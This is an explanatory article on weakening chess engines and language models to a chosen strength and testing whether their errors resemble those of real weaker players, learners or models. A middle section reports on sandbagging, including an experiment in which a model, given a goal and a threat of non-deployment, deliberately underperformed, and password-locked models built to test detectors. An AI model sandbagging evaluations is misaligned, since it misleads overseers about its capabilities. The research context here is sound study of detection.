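# Weakening AI systems to a chosen strength, and testing whether the weakness is realistic

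## What it means to weaken a system to a chosen strength

Weakening an AI system means deliberately lowering its measured performance on a task. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans since about 2005, so a website that wants to offer an amateur a fair game has to make its program play worse, and it usually lets the amateur choose how much worse. People now have similar uses for weakened language models, which write text one fragment at a time. A teacher may want one that answers like a struggling pupil, and a researcher may want one that scores like a smaller model. In each case, somebody picks a strength, meaning performance on a stated scale such as a game rating or accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), and adjusts a dial, the setting that controls how far performance drops. Usually there is also a weak reference, which is the real player, learner or model that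 the weakened system should resemble.

A weakened system can match the reference's strength without resembling it. Suppose a quiz has 100 chess positions and offers four moves for each, lettered A to D. One position comes from *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, a post by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues about a program that learned from human games to predict human moves. In that position the pawn move b6 is tempting but wrong, and Maia predicts that players stop choosing it at a rating of around 1500, close to the average on the chess site Lichess. Three contestants take the quiz, and each scores 40. A novice plays b6 here; she gets the 40 easiest positions right and mostly falls for whatever looks good in the others. A strong engine plays the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random from the rest, so it may choose b6 or a move that no human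 would consider, and its correct answers are spread across easy and hard positions. A language model answers D to everything and scores 40 because D happens to be the right answer in 40 of the positions.

The score therefore shows only whether a weakened system reached the target strength. It doesn't show whether the system fails the same items as the weak reference or makes the same kinds of errors. With the novice as the reference, the engine and the letter-picker both reach the target, but they don't match the novice in which items they fail or what kinds of errors they make. Realism is how closely a weakened system's errors resemble the reference's at the same strength.

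Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured these properties in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* They trained a language model with four billion parameters on the answers of a smaller model from the same family, then scaled the effect of that training up or down to target a chosen fraction of the original model's accuracy. To check which questions the weakened model failed, they estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of twelve respondents (six models, each at two settings) and compared the weakened model's accuracy on the easy, medium and hard thirds (the difficulty profile). To check what kinds of errors it made, they took the questions that the original model answers correctly, where a mistake reflects withheld rather than missing ability, and counted how often each kind of wrong answer occurred (the error distribution).

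On four-option reasoning questions, with the dial at the point where overall accuracy nearly matched, the profiles came out like this:

| | Overall | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reference | 0.734 | 0.833 | 0.867 | 0.152 |
| Weakened model | 0.753 | 0.782 | 0.797 | 0.414 |

(The overall column also includes questions whose difficulty could not be determined from the twelve respondents.) The weakened model still solves hard questions that the smaller model gets wrong. Each difficulty third contains fewer than a hundred questions for the weakened model, so chance could explain the gaps on easy and medium questions, but the gap on hard questions is too wide to be explained that way. The weakened model also chose D 46 percent of the time, whereas the weak reference gave no letter more than 28 percent of the time. At lower targets, the weakened model drifted towards answering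 D almost always. Gan and colleagues ran each training set-up once, and they treat every such verdict as specific to one weak reference, one set of tasks and one way of sorting errors.

### Who needs a weaker system

How much this matters depends on the use. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) recounts that games against chess engines became less fun and less instructive as the engines improved, and that chess sites responded with engines that calculate less far ahead. *Minibal* (2026), on game programs that aim for close games, argues that an opponent who seems unbeatable discourages people from exploring other strategies and from playing again, though it reports no trials with human players. For a casual game, the right strength may be enough. A training partner also needs to make the kinds of mistakes people make, because a player who practises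 punishing blunders that no human makes will rarely get to use the skill. Maia Chess' *introducing maia* likens an engine with restricted search to ordinary Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, with a lot of noise added. An engine and a person with the same rating can still play differently. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) found that an engine set to 1500 turned good positions into wins more reliably than people rated 1500 to 1520.

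Teachers and designers of teaching software need a simulated learner whose mistakes have the same causes as a pupil's. A child who adds fractions by adding the numerators and then the denominators will get 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, and will make the same mistake again tomorrow. A simulated pupil that makes as many mistakes at random gives the teacher nothing to diagnose. However, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) caution in *Playing Dumb* that novice-like errors alone do not establish that a simulation reflects what the student knows, since a model can draw on knowledge the student lacks while role-playing fluently.

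Researchers who study evaluations want models that imitate weaker ones so that they can check whether a test would expose a model that scores below its ability. Some build models that behave this way until the user enters a password. These models are useful mainly if the imitation is realistic, because catching one that answers D to every question is little evidence that a detector would catch subtler cases.

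A cap on how hard a system optimises is meant to stop it from pushing an objective to its extreme and finding actions that score well but do harm. The cap can limit the system's search or have it draw from a broad set of good-enough actions. Because the system doesn't have to match a weak reference, it can make mistakes that no human or smaller model would and still serve its purpose, provided that the limit holds and the actions it allows are acceptable. The cap does not depend on those mistakes being realistic, though realism might matter if people had to anticipate them to supervise the system.

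### Ratings and evaluations

In two-player games the usual scale of strength is the Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E = 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over 100 games that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula does not distinguish them. Read backwards, it turns a match result into a rating difference, d = 400 · log10(E/(1 − E)), so that a 60 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

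The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so a rating list must fix at least one player's rating as an anchor before it can assign any others. According to Stockfish's documentation, ratings from groups with different anchors are not comparable. An engine rated 1500 on a scale of engines may be stronger or weaker than a person rated 1500 on Lichess. The conditions of play also matter, above all the time each side has to think.

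Elo is based on the results of whole games. To judge a single move, analysts use an engine's evaluation of the position. Engines traditionally gave this evaluation in pawns, so +1.00, or 100 centipawns, meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. In current versions of Stockfish, +1.00 instead means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Analysts measure how bad a move is by subtracting the evaluation after it from the evaluation after the best move. Losing 100 centipawns lowers a player's chance of winning much more in a level game than in one where the player is already winning by a queen, so McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg convert each evaluation into the share of human games won from positions with that evaluation. They define a blunder as any move that lowers the player's chance of winning by ten percentage points or more.

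### Search and policy

Stockfish chooses its moves by minimax search. It looks ahead through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, evaluates the positions at the end of these lines, and assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself. A move by one side is a ply, and depth is the number of plies the engine looks ahead. Seeing a forced checkmate in five moves takes depth 9, which covers five moves by the engine and four replies. Most positions offer 20 to 40 moves, so the number of lines grows far too fast to explore them all. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot change the choice, and Stockfish also discards many that look poor, so at depth 50 it considers about 1.5 moves per ply on average. Limiting depth is the oldest way to weaken a chess engine, but with this much pruning, the same depth can involve very different amounts of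 calculation in different engines.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, and its open-source counterpart Leela use a neural network that gives, for any position, a policy (a probability for each possible move) and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then explores a limited number of continuations, mostly from moves that the policy and the results so far favour, and the program plays the move it explored most. A program can also skip the search and play straight from the policy, as Maia does. Maia's policy estimates what a person would play, so the natural measure of its success is move agreement, the share of positions in which it picks the move the real player made. Other ways to weaken a system include sampling more loosely from its policy and training it on weaker players' games.

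### How a language model picks an answer

A language model has a policy too, over fragments of text. These fragments, called tokens, are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a number for every token it could produce next, the token's logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

in which z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. On a four-option question the choice comes down to the logits of the letters at the point where the answer goes.

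Suppose that A, B, C and D have logits of 3, 1, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the model answers A 76 percent of the time, B and C 10 percent each, and D 4 percent. At a temperature of 2, it answers A 51 percent of the time, B and C 19 percent each, and D 11 percent. Close to zero, the model always gives the top answer, and at very high temperatures all four letters approach 25 percent. Raising the temperature makes errors more common, but A remains the most likely answer. Adding a constant to D's logit on every question instead shifts answers towards D regardless of the question's content, starting with questions where D was already close to being the top answer. Gan and colleagues traced much of their weakened model's preference for D to a nearly constant shift of this kind.

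### Sandbagging, and what a low score leaves open

The person who weakens a system knows that it is performing below its ability, but someone who sees only its score does not. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on an evaluation, whether because of instructions, training or the system's own strategy. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes developer-induced sandbagging, which researchers build into a model to study hidden ability, from model-initiated sandbagging, which arises from a model's learned objectives or behaviour. Ordinary failures and refusals on safety grounds are not sandbagging.

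Some definitions of sandbagging require a motive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the term as covering models that strategically underrepresent their abilities where this may be in their interests. The paper also separates capability from propensity. A model that fails on request is capable of sandbagging, but this is little evidence about whether it would do so unasked. More generally, the paper advises against mentalistic language that the evidence does not warrant, which is a good reason to define sandbagging by performance and treat motive as a separate question.

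The sources disagree about whether models sandbag spontaneously. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of spontaneous attempts. Cacioli's *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) lists strategic underperformance among the spontaneous behaviours of some models. The disagreement depends largely on an experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It then did worse, and its written reasoning stated that it needed to underperform. Nobody told the model to fail, but the prompt supplied both the goal and the threat, so "spontaneous" seems too strong a word for the result.

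Whether or not a model has a motive to underperform, a low score alone does not show whether an ability is absent or unused. This matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities, where people find a low score reassuring. Jiao and colleagues give two rival hypotheses about a model that plays a novice. It may have less knowledge available in that role, or it may have the same knowledge and use it differently. Both hypotheses predict the same low score, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as the pattern of errors, the model's internal states, or an intervention that restores the better answers. A score significantly below chance on a forced-choice test is the one exception, which Cacioli takes from the tests neuropsychologists use to detect feigned impairment. A respondent who cannot answer scores at chance, so scoring significantly lower requires access to the right answers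 in order to avoid them.

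## How weaker players, learners and models actually err

Making a weakened system fail realistically requires a description of how the weaker player, learner or model it imitates fails. The most detailed record comes from chess, where amateurs have played hundreds of millions of games online and computers have proved the correct result for some positions.

### Blunders in solved positions

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every such position and stored it in a table called a tablebase. They count a move as a blunder if it worsens that result, for instance by turning a win into a draw. Unlike McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's threshold of ten percentage points, this definition doesn't require estimating winning chances.

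The researchers took such positions from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They excluded positions that were already lost, since no move could make the outcome worse. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players. For the amateurs, they focused on games with three minutes per side.

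They looked at the player's rating, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. Their simplest measure of difficulty is the blunder potential β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 12 of 20 legal moves throw away a win, β is 0.6, and a player who moved at random would blunder 60 percent of the time. Real players do much better. Suppose a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. The blunder rate is then

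β / (c − (c − 1)β),

and this curve fits the data quite well with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half the moves are blunders, it gives a blunder rate of 6 percent for amateurs and 1 percent for the top players. When nine moves in ten are blunders, the rates are 38 and 8 percent.

Random errors produce a different curve, with too many blunders in safe positions and far too few in dangerous ones. An engine that plays a random legal move one time in eight and otherwise plays perfectly has a blunder rate of β/8. This matches the amateurs' rate at β = 0.5. At β = 0.2, the engine blunders 2.5 percent of the time and the amateurs 1.6 percent. At β = 0.9, the engine blunders 11 percent of the time and the amateurs 38 percent.

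Higher-rated players blundered less, by roughly the same proportion at every level of blunder potential (β). However, blunder potential made more difference than rating. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often at any given β than amateurs rated 1800 did when β was 0.2 higher. Time remaining mattered mostly in the last ten seconds or so. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, perhaps because people think longest when they don't know what to do.

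To compare the three influences directly, Anderson and colleagues trained decision trees to predict whether a player had blundered. Exactly half of the amateur decisions in their sample were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time left | 0.53 |
| Ratings of both players | 0.55 |
| Blunder potential | 0.73 |
| All measures of difficulty | 0.75 |
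| Difficulty, ratings and time | 0.75 |

Skill still matters. A player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, because small differences in the error rate add up over a game. The ranking also depends on the sample, in which difficulty varied enormously. When the researchers held the position fixed, using 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, rating alone predicted blunders with 62 percent accuracy. Comparing players on equally difficult decisions therefore shows differences in skill that are hard to see in the pooled data.

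In several of the most common positions, however, the blunder rate stayed about the same as ratings rose, and in a few it went up. Players in those few positions had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so the stronger ones were not taking a calculated risk. The study doesn't explain why they erred more. An engine that gets slightly worse in every position as its strength is lowered would never reproduce this. All of these results come from simplified endings, and most from very fast games, so the relative importance of skill, time and difficulty could differ in a slow game with a full board.

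### Two populations rated 1500

Players with the same rating can make different mixes of these errors. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* compares games that Stockfish played against itself at a 1500 setting with Lichess games between people rated 1500 to 1520. For positions in which White has a given expected score, it looks at what White went on to score. The expected score is calculated from the engine's evaluation and calibrated on the results of earlier games.

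| White's expected score | Engine, from move 15 | People, from move 15 | Engine, from move 30 | People, from move 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Across these and four other comparisons, the engine scored about 0.08 points more than people from equally good positions. The gap reached 0.17 for the largest advantage at move 30. The paper attributes the gap to people's calculation errors and time pressure.

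Because each game is between equals, White's average result is close to half a point in both populations, whatever their strength. The populations differ only once a player is ahead. People lose more of an advantage than the engine does, so a player who falls behind has a better chance of recovering against a person than against the engine. This substantially changes what someone learns by training against the engine.

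The gap has two possible explanations, and the comparison can't separate them. The engine may be stronger than these people, since its 1500 and theirs come from different scales, or the two may be equally strong overall but err at different moments. Even on one site, a rating doesn't have a fixed meaning. Park (2026) notes in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* that Lichess uses a rating system called Glicko-2 instead of Elo, and that the score that goes with a given rating difference changes with the players' level and the time control. A better test would have the engine play these people, adjust it until it scored 50 percent, and then compare how well each side converts its advantages. The existing comparison omits the number of human games and their time control, so 0.08 is best read as a rough estimate.

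### Positions with several plausible moves

An evaluation gives the value of a position under strong play, but it doesn't show how hard that play is to find. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models this difficulty using the gap Δ between the engine's evaluations of the best and second-best moves. In the model, a player chooses the better of the two with probability

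p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is the size of gap that the player can reliably notice. Barthelemy sets it at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. If the gap is 50 centipawns, a beginner finds the best move 62 percent of the time and an expert 99 percent. Over eight plies with the same gap each time, the beginner has about a 2 percent chance of finding the engine's whole line, and the expert about 95 percent.

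When Barthelemy applied the model to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, the best lines were hard for beginners and intermediate players across a wide range of evaluations. For experts they were hard mainly when the position was close to equal, which is when many moves are viable. These skill levels are hypothetical, because Barthelemy applied assumed sensitivities to games between elite players and used no data on how weak players move. The model also treats missing the best move as a failure even when the second-best is almost as good, so a position can be rated very difficult and still offer few chances to make a serious mistake.

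There is more direct evidence in the tablebase data. In positions with only one sound move, Anderson and colleagues found that blunders became more common as the number of alternatives grew. They also became more common when the opponent would have had trouble finding the right reply to a blunder. A mistake that is hard to punish is also hard to recognise as a mistake. (Where a position contained only a single blunder, this second relationship was reversed, and the researchers leave the reason open.)

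A position that an engine considers equal can also be harder for humans to play from one side than from the other. Park collected 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish evaluated within 10 centipawns of zero and that Lichess players had reached 16.1 million times in total. After adjusting for ratings, the results still tended to favour one side, typically by about two percentage points. The advantage measured in one group of accounts predicted the advantage in a separate group with a slope of 0.69, where 1 would mean that it carried over in full. The side that did worse also spent longer thinking. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and some of the effect may come from players choosing openings they know well. An engine whose mistakes depend only on the evaluation would not be expected to reproduce the effect.

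### Why learners' wrong answers cluster

Learners are also drawn to particular mistakes, and writers of multiple-choice tests deliberately use these as wrong options, known as distractors. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) bases its distractors on misconceptions from student interviews where possible. For some questions, five or six distractors were written and the ones students picked most were kept. Another method is to ask the question without options and use the most popular wrong answers as distractors.

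A standard example from physics is the belief that motion requires an active force, which *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2021) lists among the misconceptions of new undergraduates. When asked which forces act on a ball that is still rising after a throw, a student with this belief will look for an option with an upward force. Classmates who share the belief will choose the same option, while students who guess will spread across all of them. Individual students can be less consistent. According to *Model Analysis*, students moving from a naive idea to the correct one often hold both for a while, so their inconsistent answers can come from a mixture of ideas rather than from having none.

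Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure clustering by an effective number of distractors,

D′ = 2^H, with H = −Σ p_i log2 p_i,

where p_i is the share of the wrong answers that went to distractor i. If 16 students answer wrongly and all choose the same option, D′ is 1. If they spread evenly over four options, D′ is 4. An older measure by Bao and Redish uses squared shares instead. For four distractors it works out as Γ = 2(√(Σ p_i²) − ½), which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 when everyone picks the same option.

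The two measures can disagree. Suppose one class gives 13 wrong answers, split 10, 1, 1 and 1, and another gives 10, split 5, 5, 0 and 0. D′ is 2.2 for the first class and 2.0 for the second, which makes the second look more concentrated. Γ is 0.56 for the first and 0.41 for the second, which reverses the order. Γ uses squares, which give most weight to the largest group, whereas D′ uses entropy, which responds more to how many options are in use. Γ is therefore better for checking whether a simulated class shares one dominant misconception. Both measures need to be read alongside the score, because a strong cluster suggests a widespread misconception only if many students got the question wrong. *A computational model for the evolution of learning physical micro-contents* (2024) describes how Bao and Redish plot concentration against score for this reason.

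Diener and colleagues tried their measure on a standard mechanics test that physics students in Botswana took in two successive years, 48 in the first and 206 in the second. They picked out seven questions that had few correct answers and tightly clustered wrong ones. In both years, about 80 percent of the wrong answers to these questions matched a misconception that earlier research had documented. The researchers also split each year's students at the median total score. Among students who got a question wrong, those in the higher-scoring half were more likely to choose the misconception in 13 of 14 comparisons. If this holds more widely, a simulated learner's errors need to become less frequent and more systematic as it improves.

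Clustering of wrong answers does not prove that there is a misconception, because a mistake in the answer key also produces a cluster. Answers that come from a single misconception can also be spread over several options and look like guessing, so someone who knows the subject still has to read the question.

### Mistakes that language models share

Language models often choose the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 0.843, less than the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one model correctly answered 98.4 percent of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option substantially more often than the one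 third of the time expected from random choice among three wrong options. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for models of similar size. It was also higher for more accurate models, which resembles the pattern among the physics students.

A model that chooses the tempting distractor every time can still use all four letters about equally, because the distractor may be B on one question and D on the next. None of the twelve respondents that Gan and colleagues used to estimate difficulty gave any one letter more than 30 percent of the time. However, in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after accounting for overall skill, and that this result depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. A weakened model that favours one letter would imitate most small models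 poorly, though it would imitate Llama-3.2-1B better.

### The difficulty profile

To compare accuracy on easy, medium and hard items, a researcher has to decide which items are hard. One way is the two-parameter item-response model, in which a respondent of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difficulty b is the ability at which a respondent has a 50 percent chance of success. The discrimination a controls how sharply the item separates weak respondents from strong ones. If b = 0 and a = 2, increasing ability from −1 to 1 raises the chance of success from 12 to 88 percent; with a = 0.5, the chance rises only from 38 to 62 percent. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the item's difficulty taking the place of the opponent's rating.

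Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a = 2. The weak reference has an ability of 0 and the original system an ability of 2. Spoiling 48 percent of the original system's answers at random lowers its overall accuracy to the reference's.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
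| Weak reference | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| Original with random spoiling | 0.523 | 0.515 | 0.462 | 0.500 |

The spoiled system fails nearly half of the easy items and still solves nearly half of the hard ones.

Researchers estimate a, b and θ together from a table of who answered what correctly, and a small table limits how well they can do this. In a simulation with about as many respondents as their own study, Gan and colleagues recovered the order of the items' difficulties well (a rank correlation of about 0.93) but the order of their discriminations much less well (about 0.60). They therefore use the model only to sort items into thirds. Items that everyone or no one solves have no finite difficulty estimate, and excluding them left 339 of the study's 492 reasoning questions.

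The weak reference was one of the six models whose answers determined the difficulties, so its own mistakes helped to label questions as hard. Its accuracy of 0.15 on the hard third is probably somewhat lower than it would be if only other models had set the labels. It is also below the 0.25 expected from guessing on four-option questions, and tempting wrong options may explain part of that gap. A respondent that is trying its best can therefore score below chance on a selected group of questions. A below-chance score is good evidence that a respondent is deliberately avoiding correct answers only if selection and shared misconceptions cannot explain it.

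The formula also makes assumptions that may not hold in real data. It lets accuracy fall towards zero as ability drops, although guessing normally keeps multiple-choice scores above zero. When a is positive, it also assumes that greater ability always raises the chance of success, which is false for the chess positions where stronger players blundered more. For chess, blunder potential can replace b, and the profile becomes the blunder rate in safe, moderately dangerous and very dangerous positions.

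### The error distribution

The remaining comparison is between kinds of error. After sorting each system's errors into the same categories, a researcher has two lists of shares, p and q, and can measure how far apart they are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each list with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p_i log2(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log2(q_i/m_i).

A category with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they have no category in common.

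Suppose that 75 percent of a pupil's errors in adding fractions come from adding the numerators together and the denominators together, and 25 percent are slips in arithmetic. A simulated pupil's errors are 25 percent the first kind, 25 percent slips and 50 percent answers with no recognisable method. Averaging the two pupils gives 50, 25 and 25 percent for the three kinds of error. The Jensen-Shannon divergence multiplies each pupil's share of each error by the base-2 logarithm of that share divided by the average share, then adds the results. The real pupil's sum is 0.75 · log2(1.5) = 0.439, and the simulated pupil's is 0.25 · log2(0.5) + 0.5 · log2(2) = 0.25. Slips contribute zero to both because their share is the same for each pupil. The divergence is the mean of the two sums, 0.34.

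The divergence can be low even when one category is clearly off, because it averages over all the categories. At matched accuracy, the letters chosen by Gan and colleagues' weakened model diverged by only 0.036 from those of its weak reference, despite the weakened model's preference for D. What the divergence detects also depends on how the errors are sorted. Sorting by letter exposes a preference for D but hides a shared misconception whose option moves from letter to letter, and sorting by type of mistake does the reverse. The divergence also ignores which items the errors fell on. Move agreement is stricter in this respect because it compares choices position by position.

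Small samples inflate the estimated divergence, because two random samples from the same source rarely have exactly the same shares. Gan and colleagues therefore split one system's errors in half, measure the divergence between the halves, and treat a difference as real only if it exceeds that level.

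## Cutting search, time and speed of action

A designer can weaken a program by making it search fewer plies deep, examine fewer positions, or use less time, or by giving it a network that has learned less. None of these changes is based on how people make mistakes. The program's mistakes depend on which resource the designer cuts and how the program searches.

### The horizon

A plain minimax search to depth 4 finds every tactic that succeeds within four plies, even if nearly all the legal moves are blunders. Beyond that depth, it relies entirely on its evaluation of the final position. Its blunder rate is therefore close to zero for short tactics and jumps for those just longer than four plies, whereas the amateurs in Anderson and colleagues' tablebase study blundered more often as positions became more dangerous. Unlike the engine, many people can follow a familiar plan for ten moves and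 still overlook a capture two plies away.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) gives a chess position in which a shallow search misses a coming loss. Black is in check, and a search of depth 2 moves the king to h8. White then advances a pawn to f5, trapping Black's rook. The search stops before any piece is captured, so the position still looks fine. Black can delay the loss for two moves by giving check with a bishop, and only a search of depth 9 detects it. Black should have moved a pawn to g6, which stops White's pawn. Of 50 grandmaster games, 52 percent contained at least one position in which searches of depth 2 and depth 8 disagreed significantly about the value of the best move.

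Because modern engines prune their search, a shallow Stockfish usually finds short tactics but can miss some that a full search would find. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that when Stockfish reports a depth, it has followed promising lines further than that and poor-looking ones less far. According to Stockfish's documentation, the engine therefore misses some short mates until it reaches high depths, although plain minimax would find them early. Depth-limited engines still predict human moves less well than programs trained on human games.

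A designer can cap a search by depth, number of positions (nodes) or time. According to *Playing Strength*, a page on ChessProgramming.org, time is roughly proportional to nodes, and nodes grow as b^d, where d is the depth and b the effective number of moves considered per ply. With Stockfish's b of 1.5, a search to depth 50 visits about 640 million positions. A search that considered 30 moves at every ply would visit that many by depth 6. Doubling the nodes adds about 1.7 plies to the first search and 0.2 to the second.

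Searching to a fixed depth takes little computation in a simple ending and much more in a crowded middlegame, so the program's effort varies widely from move to move. A time limit evens this out, but the program then plays better on a faster computer. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, counts searches instead, so that faster hardware finishes sooner without changing the playing strength. Whatever the unit, the cap has to be severe before an amateur notices it. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) cites an estimate of about 3150 Elo for Stockfish 8 at depth 21, when the highest human rating was 2872.

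### Why small trees fall into traps

Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed search depth. It grew out of Go programs that had no evaluation function and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Each of these simulations updates the average result for the moves that led to it, and the search returns more often to moves with good averages.

A search that values moves by averaging results can underestimate a threat if it is cut short. Suppose a move allows 30 replies, of which one wins for the opponent and 29 lead to an even game. Minimax values the move at −1, a certain loss, but an average over equal trials of each reply is about −0.03. The average approaches −1 only as the search keeps returning to the winning reply. If the win takes several moves, the search has to find the opponent's winning move at each step.

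Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, measured how common traps are in chess and how well a sampling search detects them. They define a trap as a position, reached by one bad move, from which the opponent can force a win; its level is the length of that win in plies. About 12 percent of the positions they took from 47 plies into grandmaster games offered the player a move into a trap of level 5 or less. When they gave a sampling search as many nodes as minimax needs to detect a given trap, it detected traps at level 3. But in a position with a level-5 trap, it valued the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, which is almost the same. Even when they started the search inside the trap and allowed it ten times minimax's nodes, its estimate stayed above −0.15 for traps at level 5 or higher. The search spent nearly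 70 percent of its time on positions deeper than the trap.

Those programs evaluated positions with random play. AlphaZero-type programs use their neural network instead, which helps a great deal, but a small tree has a different weakness. At each position the search follows the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, P(a) the network's probability for it, n(a) the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to the position, and c a constant. Suppose that the opponent has two replies which look equally good, and that the network gives one of them 98 percent and the other, which happens to be the refutation, 2 percent. The search first tries the refutation when 0.02 exceeds 0.98/(1 + n), after about 49 visits to the other reply. Braun's program gives untried moves a reduced starting value, which delays it further. Since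 this position is only one of many in the tree, 49 visits to it may take hundreds of simulations in all. A program with 20 simulations simply plays on the network's first impression of the reply.

Ladders in Go are a well-known case. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and whether the group escapes can depend on a single stone far away. Beginners learn to read ladders early because each move is forced. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs*, point out that programs often need search to handle ladders, so a program with fewer simulations may play well for most of a game and then lose a group in a way no player of its rating would.

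How serious this is depends on the program. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that in Breakthrough, a simpler board game, making the simulations prefer good captures and play or block immediately decisive moves was enough to handle shallow traps. Adding a solver, which marks a position as lost once the search has proved it, also helped with these traps. A designer who wants a weak program without absurd oversights can keep such safeguards while reducing the number of simulations.

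### Strength against simulations

Braun's results show that playing strength changes unevenly with the search budget. He trained a chess program from scratch on its own games, then played the finished network against Stockfish 13 at several search budgets, in matches of 100 games. The ratings are anchored to Stockfish searching fixed numbers of nodes, not to human players.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
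|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points, and the two largest budgets ran several lines in parallel, which may have weakened them somewhat, but the trend is clear. By the Elo formula, a program with its search cut by 90 percent, from 100,000 to 10,000, would still score 31 percent against the original. The same proportional cut from 1,000 to 100 would leave it scoring 6 percent. The first searches correct the network's worst misjudgments, while later ones mostly confirm the choice the program would already have made. Tests of Stockfish 9 on rebel13.nl similarly found that doubling an engine's speed helped less as games became longer.

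Changing the search budget therefore affects strength very little over most of its range and too much over the rest. Wu and colleagues describe a catastrophic drop in strength once the number of simulations falls below a threshold, and they recommend weakening the choice of move instead of the search. Cutting search also can't make a program weaker than it is with no search at all, and Braun's program still plays at 1,658 without any.

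More search can even make play worse. Researchers in the 1980s found artificial games in which deeper minimax led to poorer decisions, which is called lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, constructed games in which Monte-Carlo tree search has the same defect. The main parameter is the critical rate, the chance that an alternative to the best move gives up a win. They prove that when this rate is 1, a search of N nodes is pathological, even with perfect evaluations, if its exploration constant is at least √(N³/(2 log N)). For 100 nodes that is about 330, against 0.4 in Ramanujan's earlier chess experiments, so the theorem describes a search that makes little use of the values it has found. Their simulations are more relevant, since pathology appeared in a range of these games.

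In 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternative moves changed which side Stockfish favoured. This overstates how often such moves turn a win into a loss, because Nguyen and Ramanujan ignored draws and counted a change from slightly better to slightly worse as a change from won to lost. Earlier work found pathology, where deeper search leads to worse play, in certain chess endings and simplified variants of other games but not as a general problem. Still, anyone who limits search to weaken a system should measure its strength at each setting, because a smaller search may not always play worse.

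### AlphaDDA

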